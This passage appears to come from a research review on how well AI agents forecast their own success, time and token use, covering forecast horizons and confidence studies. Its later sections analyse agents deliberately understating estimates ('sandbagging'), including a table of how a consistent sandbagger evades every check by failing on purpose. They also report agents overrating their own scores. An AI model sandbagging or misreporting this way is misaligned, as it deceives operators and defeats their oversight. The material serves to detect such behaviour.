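### Why the two coding studies disagree

Models were overconfident in both studies, but confidence in Claude's runs fell in Kaddour and colleagues' study and rose in Barkan and colleagues'. The experiments differ in almost every way that could affect the results.

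| | Kaddour and colleagues | Barkan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who estimates | A second copy reading the log | The working agent |
| Tasks | 100 from SWE-bench Pro | 499 from SWE-bench Verified |
| Timing | 25, 50 and 75 percent of the run | After each tool call |
| Claude models | Opus 4.5 | Mainly Sonnet models |
| Prompt during the run | Asks whether the approach is sound and whether there are signs of confusion | Gives the number of calls used and asks for the chance of success |

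The choice of estimator is probably the most important difference. A working agent has just judged its next action to be a good one, and its earlier estimates are part of the conversation, so it has reasons to become more confident. A copy reading another agent's log didn't choose the actions or make the earlier estimates, and in this case its prompt told it to look for signs of confusion. The tasks may matter too. On the harder set, agents run into more visible trouble, and lower confidence is more accurate.

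Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so this explanation is a guess. Testing it would take few resources compared with running the agents. Researchers could stop the same runs at the same step numbers and ask both the working agent and a fresh copy, using the same words. With several attempts at each task, they could also calculate the within-task measures, which neither study could do with one run per task. Li and colleagues ran each of their web research tasks eight times and also found that early estimates were weak predictors.

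The evidence on the several generations of models released since then is less direct. *AgentTime* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to forecast how long they would take on programming tasks, given varying amounts of information beforehand. More information did not consistently make either model's forecasts more accurate. It systematically lengthened Sol's forecasts, which looks more like a uniform shift than better judgement. Sol tended to stop after about half an hour almost regardless of the task, so a fixed forecast of 30 minutes would often have been close. Opus 5's working time varied much more, with a median of 93 minutes. Both models tended to overestimate how long they would take.

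*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) tests confidence-estimation methods on 900 SWE-bench Verified runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. The runs cover 305 problems, so each model attempted each problem about once. A method could therefore reach a high AUROC on these runs by estimating only how hard each problem is.

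## How far ahead an agent's estimates are informative

An operator who wants to act on an agent's estimates also has to know how early they become useful. If an agent foresees a failure 30 steps before the tests expose it, a supervisor has time to step in, but a warning one step ahead is of little use. The forecast horizon measures this as the longest lead before the resolution point at which the agent's estimates still beat the tracking baseline.

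### Measuring the horizon

A grader can calculate the horizon from a set of finished runs:

1. Fit the tracking baseline on other runs and use it to mark each run's resolution point, or the last step if the baseline never settles.
2. Give each estimate a lead, which is the number of steps between it and the resolution point.
3. For each lead, calculate the agent's skill: 1 − (agent's Brier score / baseline's Brier score).
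4. Resample whole tasks to get an interval for the skill at each lead.
5. Start at the shortest lead and move outwards until the interval includes zero. The last lead before that is the forecast horizon.

A skill of 1 means the estimates are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than the baseline. In the earlier example of 300 runs, agent B's skill one step before the result was 1 − 0.085/0.21 = 0.60. Two steps before, it was 0, so B's horizon is one step. Agent A had no skill at either point.

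The invented figures below come from 200 longer runs.

| Lead in steps | Baseline's Brier score | Agent's Brier score | Skill | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.18 to 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.06 to 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.16 |
| 40 | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.04 | −0.16 to 0.08 |

The agent's estimates are informative up to 10 steps ahead. Its own score is best one step ahead, but its skill relative to the baseline is highest five steps ahead, because the baseline scores nearly as well as the agent by the last step. The interval at 20 steps does not rule out some foresight, so a larger sample might show a longer horizon.

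Overconfident estimates can fall below zero on a curve like this even when they are informative. In Kaddour and colleagues' coding study, GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates before starting had a skill of about −0.4 relative to a constant forecast, even though they may have ranked tasks slightly better than chance. The grader should also draw a second curve after recalibrating the estimates on other runs. If only the second curve is above zero, the estimates are informative, but their original values shouldn't be taken literally.

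The resolution point is when the evidence settles the outcome, which may be long after the run was lost. Suppose an agent deletes a file it needs at step 10 and the tests reveal the loss at step 40. Foresight is most valuable during those 30 steps, when the run is already lost but an observer can't yet tell. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) marks the earlier moment by finding the first critical error that the agent never corrected. Such labels can be unreliable. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted agents from intermediate states of failed runs. They found that the chance of success did not drop at 66 percent of the steps that people or language models had marked as the first mistake.

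### The choice of clock

An agent that always learns the outcome exactly five steps before the resolution point can seem to learn it early or late, depending on how the grader measures time.

| | Resolves and ends at step 10 | Resolves and ends at step 50 | Resolves at step 50, ends at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps elapsed when the agent learns | 5 | 45 | 45 |
| Fraction of the run | 50% | 90% | 45% |
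| Lead before resolution | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The agent seems to have the earliest insight in the last case when timing is measured as a fraction of the run, but only because it continued for 50 steps after the outcome was clear. This fraction is also unknown until the run ends, so an operator has to use the fraction of the step budget instead.

An agent's foresight is best measured by lead before resolution, the number of steps left until the outcome is settled, but an operator can't know that number during a run either. Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, demonstrated the problem with medical insurance records. They trained models to predict childbirth from one month of records, taken three months before the delivery. The models did well on test data chosen in the same way. Performance collapsed when the models had to predict from everyone's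 January records who would give birth that year, because many of the women who gave birth late in the year were not yet pregnant in January.

*The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models* (Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues, 2021) compared four ways of timing sepsis predictions on the same hospital data. The best AUROC was 0.91 when the prediction was made a fixed time before onset, and 0.75 to 0.78 under the other three schemes, which included predicting at regular intervals. The size of the effect depended on the algorithm. Between fixed timing and regular intervals, the AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.57 for extra trees, but only from 0.78 to 0.76 for XGBoost.

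Counting back from the end can also leak the outcome. Suppose failures resolve at about step 20 and successes at about step 60. At a lead of five steps, the estimates come from about step 15 in failed runs and step 55 in successful ones. An agent that becomes more confident of success with every step will then appear to have foresight. To prevent this, the grader should give the baseline the step number and fit it to all steps together, not separately at each lead. The baseline will then rate any run still undecided at step 30 as likely to succeed, and will mark those runs as resolved much earlier.

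It therefore makes sense to report two curves. The first is plotted against the time left before resolution and measures foresight. The second is plotted against steps elapsed and includes only runs still going at each step, so an operator can use it to judge how far to trust an estimate that arrives at, say, step 15.

### Runs of unequal length

A lead of 40 steps exists only in runs that took at least 40 steps to resolve, so different points on a skill curve come from different sets of runs. Suppose half the runs resolve at step 10 and half at step 50, and the baseline's Brier score is the same in both groups. The agent has a skill of 0.4 throughout the short runs and none in the long ones. The combined curve is 0.2 for leads up to 10 steps and zero after that. The grader would report a horizon of 10 steps only because the short runs are that long, even though the agent's skill did not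 change during any run.

Real agents' runs vary enough in length for this to matter. In *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of small models on crafting and shopping tasks, over a third of the runs ended within two rounds. The grader should report how many runs contribute at each lead and draw separate curves for runs that resolved early and runs that resolved late. Comparing leads of 1 to 20 steps only in runs that lasted at least 20 steps removes the artefact, but the result then applies only to runs of that length.

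Long runs can also dominate the baseline fit because they supply more steps. *Outcome-Oriented Predictive Process Monitoring* (2017), a review of methods for predicting how business cases will end, describes the same bias in models trained on unfinished cases. Researchers in that field limit this bias by ignoring everything after about the twentieth event, and some also keep only every fifth point. A grader can instead weight each run equally.

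### Horizons for machines and economies

Engineers have a similar problem when they predict how long a worn part will last. *Metrics for Offline Evaluation of Prognostic Performance*, by Saxena, Celaya and colleagues at NASA, defines two measures that suit forecasts of time and cost.

The *prognostic horizon* is the time between the first acceptable forecast and the actual failure. A forecast is acceptable if it puts at least a chosen probability, β, within a fixed margin, α, of the true failure time. Suppose a pump fails at hour 200, the margin is 10 hours and β is one half. If the forecast made at hour 120 is the first to put at least half its probability between hours 190 and 210, the prognostic horizon is 80 hours.

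*Alpha-lambda accuracy* measures whether the forecast of remaining life is within a fraction α of the true value at a chosen moment, a fraction λ of the way from the first forecast to the failure. If the first forecast is at hour 100 and the pump fails at hour 200, λ = 0.5 is hour 150, when the pump has 50 hours left. With α = 0.1, the forecast then has to be between 45 and 55 hours. At hour 190 (λ = 0.9), it has to be between 9 and 11 hours.

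The shrinking margin matters for agents because an agent's forecasts can come within a fixed margin without the agent getting any better at forecasting. In an earlier example, a run used one million tokens and the agent always forecast half of the true remainder. With a fixed margin of 100,000 tokens, its forecast becomes acceptable once 800,000 tokens are gone, which gives it a prognostic horizon of 200,000 tokens. But the agent fails alpha-lambda accuracy at every point, because its forecast is always wrong by 50 percent.

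Saxena and colleagues also warn against averaging errors over a machine's whole life, because early forecasts look further ahead with less data. They recommend comparing forecasts at a fixed distance from the failure. Neither of their measures includes a tracking baseline, so a grader has to add one. They also note that wear mostly progresses in one direction. An agent, by contrast, can recover from a bad start, which makes its early warning signs less reliable.

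Economists measure horizons with almost the same formula as the skill curve. Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, define the content of a forecast s periods ahead as

C(s) = 1 − (model's mean squared error / mean squared error of the long-run average).

The content horizon is the point beyond which C(s) is zero or less. The horizons at which content drops below 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 are also reported. A threshold above zero is useful for agents too, because a grader with enough runs can detect a skill of 0.01, which is too small to change any decision.

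How far ahead an estimate is informative depends on what is being forecast. Galbraith and Tkacz point out that annual inflation, measured every month, is more predictable than monthly inflation because successive annual figures share eleven months. A forecast of an agent's total token use has a similar advantage over a forecast of its remaining tokens, because the total includes tokens the agent has already spent.

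Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, turned this idea into a statistical test. Their null hypothesis is that the forecast's expected squared error is at least as large as the variance of the quantity itself. They test it one period ahead, then two, and so on, until they cannot reject it. The maximum horizon is the last one at which they did reject it. They applied the tests to professional forecasts for the G7 countries and the euro area, made up to six quarters ahead, and found that forecasts of economic growth were informative for only about two quarters on average.

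Stopping at the first failure is justified in their setting because a rational forecast's error grows with distance, so a forecast that is useless three quarters ahead is also useless at four. The rule is less safe for skill over a tracking baseline, because the baseline also improves during the run. An agent might know something valuable 20 steps before the end that everyone can see by the last step. Its skill would then be positive at a lead of 20 steps but zero at a lead of one, and a grader who stopped at one step would miss it, so the whole curve of skill against lead is worth reporting.

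In their preferred version of the test, Breitung and Knüppel regress the actual values on the forecasts and check whether the slope is positive. For agents, the regression at each lead should also include the baseline:

Y = β₀ + β₁ × baseline + β₂ × agent's estimate + error.

A positive β₂ means the estimate adds information at that lead. This test is a simpler form of the earlier two-regression comparison, and it still works when the agent is overconfident.

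The choice of test makes a large difference in small samples. Breitung and Knüppel simulated forecasts that explained about 7 percent of the variation one period ahead and none beyond that. With 50 forecasts, the regression test found the correct horizon 59 percent of the time, and a standard comparison of squared errors found it 11 percent of the time. With 100 forecasts, the figures were 79 and 20 percent. The standard comparison usually detected no information at any horizon, so a short horizon estimated from a few dozen runs may be due more to the test than to the agent.

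### Early confidence in web research

*Last Step Matters*, by Li and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on how early agents' estimates become informative. They tested five open-weight models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on 200 questions from BrowseComp (which asks for facts that are hard to find online), 289 from its Chinese counterpart, and 157 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agents could make up to 80 tool calls per run to search the web and read pages, and they stated their confidence with each call.

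Li and colleagues divided each run of at least 11 steps into tenths and calculated AUROC at each point. At completion, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and question set. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of four measures based on token probabilities had a mean above 0.60. At 90 percent, all five means were still below 0.70. The table gives the figures for stated confidence, averaged over the three question sets.

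| Model | Success rate | 20% of run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41% | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 39% | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62% | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

Confidence was hardly more informative 70 percent of the way through a run than 20 percent of the way through. BrowseComp runs averaged 32 steps, so the sharp rise at the end came in roughly the last three steps. Combining all five signals in one classifier did not help, and using the lowest confidence so far raised the figure at the halfway point only from 0.60 to 0.62.

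Their explanation is that agents keep changing direction. In one run, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for ones with a Nobel laureate among their students, and then combined the clues. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 percent during these searches and rose to 95 percent after the last one led to the right man. The early estimates applied to searches that the agent later abandoned.

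To measure how often agents change direction, Li and colleagues looked for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one in 87 percent of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. Compared with human labels on 200 runs, the method almost never flagged a false change of direction but missed about a quarter of real ones. The correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the last change and was between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

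Task difficulty does not fully explain this pattern, although agents change direction more often on hard questions. Li and colleagues checked this by splitting GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs by how many of its eight attempts at each question succeeded. From just before the last change of direction to five steps after it, AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones. But an estimate made after the last change is also closer to the end of the run, and confidence might become more informative near the end even in runs that never change direction. Comparing runs with and without a recent change at the same distance from the end would separate the effect of the change from the effect of nearing the end.

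Starting again in a new direction is harder in command-line tasks because commands alter files. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 such tasks, half of the runs changed direction, about twice on average. Confidence halfway through had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for three models, compared with just under 0.60 for each of them on the research questions. This fits the explanation, but command-line agents also see error messages and test results as they work. Some of the difference in AUROC could therefore be post hoc tracking, and the study has no baseline that would detect it.

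The wording of the prompts is a more serious limitation. In the main prompt, Li and colleagues asked only about the next search. They tried two alternatives with one model and got a similar curve, but in both they asked whether continuing on the *current path* would lead to the right answer. They never asked for the probability of reaching the right answer by whatever route, so the study doesn't show how well these agents could have forecast that.

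The same limitation affects the finding that the agents were overconfident. Halfway through the runs, their average confidence was 77 percent, but only 31 percent of runs succeeded. These figures would not conflict if the agents were estimating the chance that their next search would be useful.

### Retrying afterwards or intervening midway

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of using the agents' confidence. In the first, the agent stops to reflect and make a new plan when its confidence drops below 80 percent during a run. In the second, the agent finishes the run and starts again if its final confidence is below 90 percent, for up to ten runs in total. Before each retry, it is told that its previous answer was probably wrong. Retrying gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, for both models tested and on all three question sets.

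The two signals differ enough in how well they detect failure to explain this. Halfway through, a threshold of 90 percent flagged almost every failed run, but only 64 percent of flagged runs failed, compared with 62 percent of all runs. At the end, the same threshold flagged 76 percent of failed runs, and 88 percent of flagged runs failed.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the two methods also respond differently to low confidence. Reflecting on a plan may be less effective than starting over, regardless of when it happens. Retrying also suits web research especially well, because searching and reading leave nothing to undo. An agent that has overwritten a database or sent an email can't simply start over.

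### Poor self-knowledge or an unpredictable task

A short horizon has at least two possible causes. The agent may have missed early signs, or there may not have been any yet. Better training could correct only the first.

One way to find out is to give another forecaster the same log. Li and colleagues had a newer model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and look for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches.

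| Part of run completed | GLM-4.7's confidence | GLM-5.1 reading the log |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0.93 | 0.81 |

The outcome was therefore more predictable halfway through than the agent's own confidence suggested. But failed searches are visible results, and simply counting them might predict the outcome as well as GLM-5.1 did. Failed searches are probably also more common on hard questions. The comparison shows that GLM-4.7's confidence left out available information, some of which a tracking baseline would have included.

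Ruan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. After the first round, these classifiers already predicted failure at least as well as a program that used only observable behaviour did in any round. The behavioural program was barely better than chance in the first round and became useful around the third or fourth. A model can thus contain information about the outcome that does not appear in its behaviour, and a better prompt or training might bring that information into its estimates.

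The classifiers that Ruan and colleagues tested may only be detecting which tasks are hard. The test tasks were new to the classifiers, but a classifier can recognize that a new task is hard without detecting whether a particular attempt is going well. Computing AUROC among attempts at the same task would separate these two abilities.

Restarting an agent many times from the same point measures more directly how predictable the outcome is at that point. Let V be the share of restarts that succeed. If V reflects everything the agent could know at that point, no forecaster can have a lower expected Brier score than the average of V(1 − V). Suppose half of all runs succeed and the baseline always predicts 0.5, which gives it a score of 0.25. If V is 0.5 at the halfway point of every run, the best possible skill there is zero and the task is unpredictable at that stage. If V is instead 0.1 in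 half the runs and 0.9 in the rest, the best possible score is 0.09 and the best possible skill is 0.64, so an agent with no skill would be missing much of what it could know about the outcome.

The outcomes of restarts can also depend on facts the agent has not seen. In the earlier example, every restart after step 10 fails because the file is gone, but an agent with no reason to suspect this can't be blamed for missing it. A grader should therefore treat the limit from restarts as optimistic and use other forecasters to find out how much of it can be achieved from the log.

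How far ahead estimates are informative may vary within one set of tasks. *Divergent Paths* (2026) notes that decisive actions come at different stages in different tasks, and argues that a good predictor must abstain until there is a signal. On two benchmarks of tool use, its predictor stopped a run only when its confidence in the outcome was at least 90 percent. It stopped 45 percent of runs early on one benchmark and 37 percent on the other, and its predictions for those runs were right 84 and 90 percent of the time, respectively. An average horizon for all runs would hide the difference between the runs stopped early and the rest.

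### Enough time to act

Saxena and colleagues define an "end of useful predictions", the moment after which better forecasts have no practical use because there isn't enough time left to repair the machine before it fails. The equivalent for agents depends on what the operator wants to do.

To rescue a run, a supervisor has to act before it is lost, which can be well before the resolution point. If the agent deletes its file at step 10 and the tests reveal the deletion at step 40, a warning at step 30 comes ten steps earlier than the baseline's but 20 steps too late to prevent the deletion. If the supervisor needs five steps to respond, the warning has to come by step 5, a lead of 35 steps. For an agent with a horizon of ten steps, the operator would do better to require approval before deletions than to rely on the agent's estimates.

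Stopping a hopeless run to save money requires much less advance warning, because a program can do it at the next step. But it is easy to overstate how much foresight saves. Suppose a run's failure becomes visible at step 60, and the run would otherwise continue to step 100. Stopping it then, under a rule based only on visible results, saves 40 steps. Using an agent that can predict failure up to ten steps ahead would save at most ten more, and the operator has to weigh that against the good runs that false alarms would end.

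Checking more often increases the number of false alarms. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, two checks each let 98 percent of successful runs continue, but if they stop different runs, only 96 percent get past both. The researchers therefore set a limit on false alarms for the whole run and divided it among six checks. When they aimed to keep 90 percent of successful runs, their classifiers saved 25 to 60 percent of generated tokens, depending on the model and task. When they aimed to keep 95 percent, the savings were 14 to 45 percent.

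The horizon is harder to measure once an operator acts on warnings. Saxena and colleagues call this the paradox of prognostics, because repairing a machine in response to a forecast removes any chance to find out whether the forecast was right. Letting a random sample of flagged runs continue, as suggested earlier, preserves some evidence of whether the warnings were right.

Deciding whether to accept a finished answer or try again doesn't require an early estimate. The web research agents' final confidence was useful for that decision, even though their earlier estimates were of little help in deciding when to intervene.

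## Detecting early estimates that are deliberately low

Some early estimates are wrong because the agent gains from getting them wrong. A sandbagged estimate is an early estimate that an agent deliberately states as worse than it believes. For a chance of success, worse means lower. For time or cost it means higher, so an agent that expects to need one hour and says three has sandbagged too. (In AI safety the word more often means deliberately scoring badly on a test, which is how Barkan and colleagues use it. An agent can sandbag an estimate and still do its best on the task.)

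A grader can observe that estimates were low, but has to infer that the agent meant them to be. Suppose an agent says 0.5 on every run and then succeeds in 70 percent of them. Several explanations fit:

| Explanation | What the agent believes | Why it says 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 0.7 | A low number brings it some gain |
| Honest caution | 0.5 | It knows of a real risk that rarely struck in these runs |
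| Miscalibration | 0.5 | It underrates its own ability |
| Default answer | Nothing definite | It gives the same number for every task |
| Safety margin | 0.7 | It reports what it can safely promise |

A default answer is the easiest to recognize because it doesn't vary with the task. For example, Hathidara's untrained agent began all 64 tasks at exactly 0.50. Defaults can also be high. Kaddour and colleagues attribute Gemini 3 Pro's near-certainty before starting to a reluctance to express uncertainty, which they distinguish from ordinary miscalibration.

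A safety margin is reasonable when an error in one direction does much more harm than an error in the other. Because token use on the same task varies so much between runs, an agent that expects to need one million tokens has good reason to request three million if running out would waste the whole run. But three million would be a misleading answer to "how many do you expect to use?" A grader can avoid the ambiguity by asking for a number that the agent will stay under in 90 percent of runs, then checking whether it does.

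A language model's intentions are hard to establish, and training can produce sandbagging without any planning by the model, because it makes low first estimates more common if they earn more reward. A grader can instead test whether the estimates would rise if low ones stopped earning more reward.

### What an agent could gain

An agent could gain from deliberately low early estimates through, for example, the reward for improvement discussed earlier, which encourages it to start as far as possible from its real belief. An agent that fully exploited this reward would give its lowest estimates to its easiest tasks, so the AUROC of its first estimates would fall below 0.5, which is easy to spot. Subtracting 0.2 from every estimate is harder to detect because it keeps the tasks in the right order.

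An agent may also gain from an easy target. If an operator judges a run against the agent's own forecast, a low forecast always helps the agent. If the forecast sets the budget, the agent can get a larger one by overstating the time or tokens it needs. Much of the extra budget would probably be wasted. In *AgentTime*, agents worked on the same tasks with different requested durations, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. Scores at the longest and shortest durations were the same for nearly two thirds of tasks, and the longest duration scored higher for about a quarter.

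Published evidence on agents' success estimates mostly shows overconfidence, the opposite of sandbagging, as in both coding studies described earlier. Across all of Kaddour and colleagues' models and methods, 62 percent of the estimates for failed runs were 0.7 or higher, while only 11 percent of the estimates for successful runs were below 0.3. The clearest exception, Claude Opus 4.5's low estimates late in its runs, came from a copy of the model reading the log. But neither experiment rewarded low estimates, so the results provide little evidence of what agents would do if they had a reason to give them.

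### Checks that use only the estimates and results

The simplest check is whether the agent succeeds more often than it said it would. If the true chance is 0.5, the success rate over 50 independent runs has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.071. An observed rate of 0.7 is therefore about three standard errors too high, and luck alone would produce a rate that high about three times in a thousand. When the stated chances r differ between runs, the equivalent figure is

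z = Σ(Y − r) / √Σ r(1 − r).

A large z shows that the estimates were too low, whatever the reason. Detecting a slight understatement takes far more data than detecting a large one. If an agent says 0.65 and succeeds 70 percent of the time, the gap reaches three standard errors only after about 800 runs.

Overconfidence can also hide sandbagging from this check. Suppose an agent believes it has an 80 percent chance of success but would actually succeed 60 percent of the time. If it deliberately reports 60 percent, it looks perfectly calibrated. Most tested agents are overconfident, so a grader should expect this.

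Another sign is a first estimate that predictably rises later, which the revision tests described earlier can detect. But an honest agent that starts out underconfident and corrects itself as it learns produces the same rise. In a sharper test, the grader locks the first estimate and asks again before the agent has done any work, explaining that the second answer won't count. The agent has learned nothing about the task in between, so a jump from 0.5 to 0.7 can't be a response to evidence. Being asked twice could itself cause the jump, so the grader should put both questions to a comparison group whose first answer never counted.

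### Changing what the estimate is worth

Random assignment gives the most direct evidence of a motive. Before each run, the grader randomly tells the agent either that its first estimate will set its target or that the estimate will only be filed. If the estimates average 0.45 in the first group and 0.60 in the second, telling the agent that its estimate would set its target lowered the average by 0.15. With a typical standard deviation of 0.25, about 100 runs per group give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1.

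The group with the lower estimate may be honest. A stake might make an overconfident agent think harder, and 0.45 might be closer to its real success rate. A third group, rewarded only for accuracy using the Brier score, can help test this. If that group estimates 0.60, more careful thought doesn't explain the 0.45. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) describes a randomized, placebo-controlled experiment on whether telling coding agents about their budget changes their results when the enforced limit stays the same. Research on sandbagging could use a similar design.

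*The Effect of Accountability Pressure and Perceived Levels of Honesty* (2021) examines a human parallel, budgetary slack, in a laboratory experiment. Budgetary slack is the gap between what people say they need and what they actually need. When participants had private information, slack was highest without accountability pressure and lowest with it.

A grader can also compare the agent's estimate with one from a separate copy of the model that has nothing to gain. Kaddour and colleagues' setup, in which a copy reads the repository before work begins, would work well for this. The agent and the copy have to receive the same information in nearly the same words. In a preliminary *AgentTime* study, changing "complete" to "finish" in the question shifted time forecasts by 7 to 11 percent, so a gap of that size between agent and copy would not show that the agent's estimate was deliberately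 low.

Using a different model for the comparison brings in that model's own biases. When Kaddour and colleagues had models judge each other's patches, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than those of other models, while Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that their estimates are accurate. In 87 percent of cases, the three models agreed before the work began on whether a run would succeed, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right.

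### The contract experiment

If an agent says it will probably fail and then bets on its own success, its choice contradicts its estimate. Barkan and colleagues' experiment with $1 contracts, described at the start, provides the best available data on whether agents' choices match their stated odds.

The study used 271 short Python tasks that all the models then in the study had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. It arranged these into 512 sequences of nine contracts, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so each contract was equally likely to be either. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it saw the result before the next offer. Accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

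Barkan and colleagues then grouped the decisions by how much the model had earned so far and looked for the stated probability that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. In every model, this threshold predicted nearly all the decisions. The thresholds also implied that the models disliked risk. Suppose gaining a dollar is worth 1 to a model and losing one is worth −1.5. It should then accept only if

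p − 1.5(1 − p) > 0,

which requires a probability above 0.6 instead of 0.5. A model that says 0.55 and declines may therefore be perfectly honest.

Consistently following a threshold does not prove that an agent's stated probabilities are truthful. For example, an agent could halve every probability before stating it and accept even-money bets whenever it believes its chance of winning is above one half. Its choices would fit a threshold of 0.25 without exception. The low threshold would reveal the understatement, because an agent that dislikes risk would not take an even-money bet with a 25 percent chance of winning. The models in the experiment had thresholds above one half, so their choices show no sign of sandbagging.

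The result has other limitations. The prompt told models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which would raise the thresholds even in a risk-neutral model. The models wrote the probability and then the decision on the same line, so the decision may have followed from the number. They also had nothing to gain from giving a low number. A test for sandbagging should reward low estimates and offer the contracts in a separate session.

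### How a consistent sandbagger escapes

An agent that understates its chances everywhere, and acts accordingly, can get past all of these checks.

| Check | How the agent escapes | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Fails on purpose until results match its estimates | Rewards for success |
| Predictable rise | Also keeps its later estimates low | Accuracy of later estimates |
| Random assignment | Understates in every group | Accuracy rewards in the group that gets them |
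| Separate copy | The copy has learned the same habit | Nothing |
| Choices | Declines contracts it would win | The profit on them |

In the extreme case, an agent able to succeed 70 percent of the time puts its chance at 50 percent, succeeds half the time, and bets accordingly. Because its behaviour is then identical to that of an honest, weaker agent, no statistical test of that behaviour can tell the two apart.

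A grader can discourage deliberately low estimates by offering the agent a contract that pays s dollars if it succeeds and costs it s dollars if it fails. If the agent believes its chance of success is 0.7, declining the contract to stay consistent with a low estimate gives up 0.4s on average. If the low estimate is worth g dollars to the agent, any stake above 2.5g makes the lie unprofitable. Paying well for success similarly discourages deliberate failure. Comparing the agent with a copy of itself is a weaker check, because the copy may share the habit of estimating low, and the agent loses nothing by that. To test for a shared habit, a developer could train two versions of the model, only one of which ever gains from low estimates, and compare their estimates afterwards.

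### Long forecasts in AgentTime

*AgentTime* is a hard case because its agents overestimate how long they will take, which could be either padding or ignorance. The main experiment tested Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code and two OpenAI models in Codex, the programs these models normally use to work as agents. It covered 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, including coding, computer use and research. Each agent forecast its time in one session and did the task in another with no time limit, so it could not stretch the work to fit the forecast.

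| Agent | Forecasts that were too long | Average overestimate (geometric mean) | Median forecast | Median time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 3 times | 15 min | 6 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 1.4 times | 15 min | 10 min |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 1.3 times | 15 min | 13 min |

The medians were identical, but the forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the time each task took, so they were not default answers. Forecasts looked more like defaults in an earlier trial on program-rebuilding tasks, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tended to guess around an hour and a half whatever the task, although GPT-5.5 needed only 17.5 minutes on average.

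The case for padding is that the agents also overrated their work afterwards. In that earlier trial, both models overrated their final scores by about 20 percentage points. Sol, tested later, sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s for work that earned less than 50. An agent that deliberately promised little and then exaggerated its results would produce both the cautious estimates and the inflated scores. Opus 5 doesn't fit this explanation, because it also tended to overestimate its time but usually underrated its score by more than 10 points.

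The evidence that the models didn't know how long their tasks would take is stronger than the evidence that they padded their forecasts. Nothing in the experiment rewarded a long forecast. When the researchers asked Sol and an earlier Fable model how long "a frontier AI agent" would take, the answers were slightly longer than the models' forecasts for themselves. An agent padding only its own time should have given the other agent a shorter figure. The models are also poor judges of time without a clock. When asked how long a finished run had taken, Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07 if it could see the original session. Its typical error grew to a factor of 5.4 without timestamps and similar cues, which are also unavailable before a task starts.

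An unstated safety margin remains possible, especially for Sol. The prompt called for a single number of minutes and didn't specify whether it should be an expectation or a promise. An estimate that is long enough 83 percent of the time would be a sensible promise. Researchers could help settle this by randomly assigning agents to three groups: one told that the forecast will become their deadline, one told that a shorter forecast will win them the job, and one told neither.

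Comparing forecasts with actual times will become less reliable as agents get better at controlling how long they work. When the researchers asked agents to work for a set period, Astra finished within 5 percent of it in 63 percent of runs. In 49 of its punctual runs on agentic tasks, it was still working near the end in 11, rechecking earlier work in 24, and idle after apparently finishing in 14. Astra had been told to use the full time, so this isn't evidence of deceit, but an agent that can delay finishing can also make its actual time match a padded forecast.

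### Padded budgets and easy targets

People pad estimates when they benefit from it, and their employers know this. *Budget Games* (2025), a guide from the Government Finance Officers Association (GFOA), calls the "Padding Play", in which departments inflate their needs, the most common game in budgeting.

Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, blames low forecasts on bonuses for hitting a target, which give managers a reason to negotiate a low target and then do whatever it takes to reach it. In one company he describes, division heads offered forecasts just high enough not to infuriate the chief executive, and the more convincingly a unit explained why it might miss its plan, the more likely it was to get an easier one. Senior managers respond by exaggerating what their staff can do, so nobody's figures are informative. Similarly, an operator who assumes that every agent deliberately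 estimates low, and raises all their estimates by 0.2, would penalize the honest agents.

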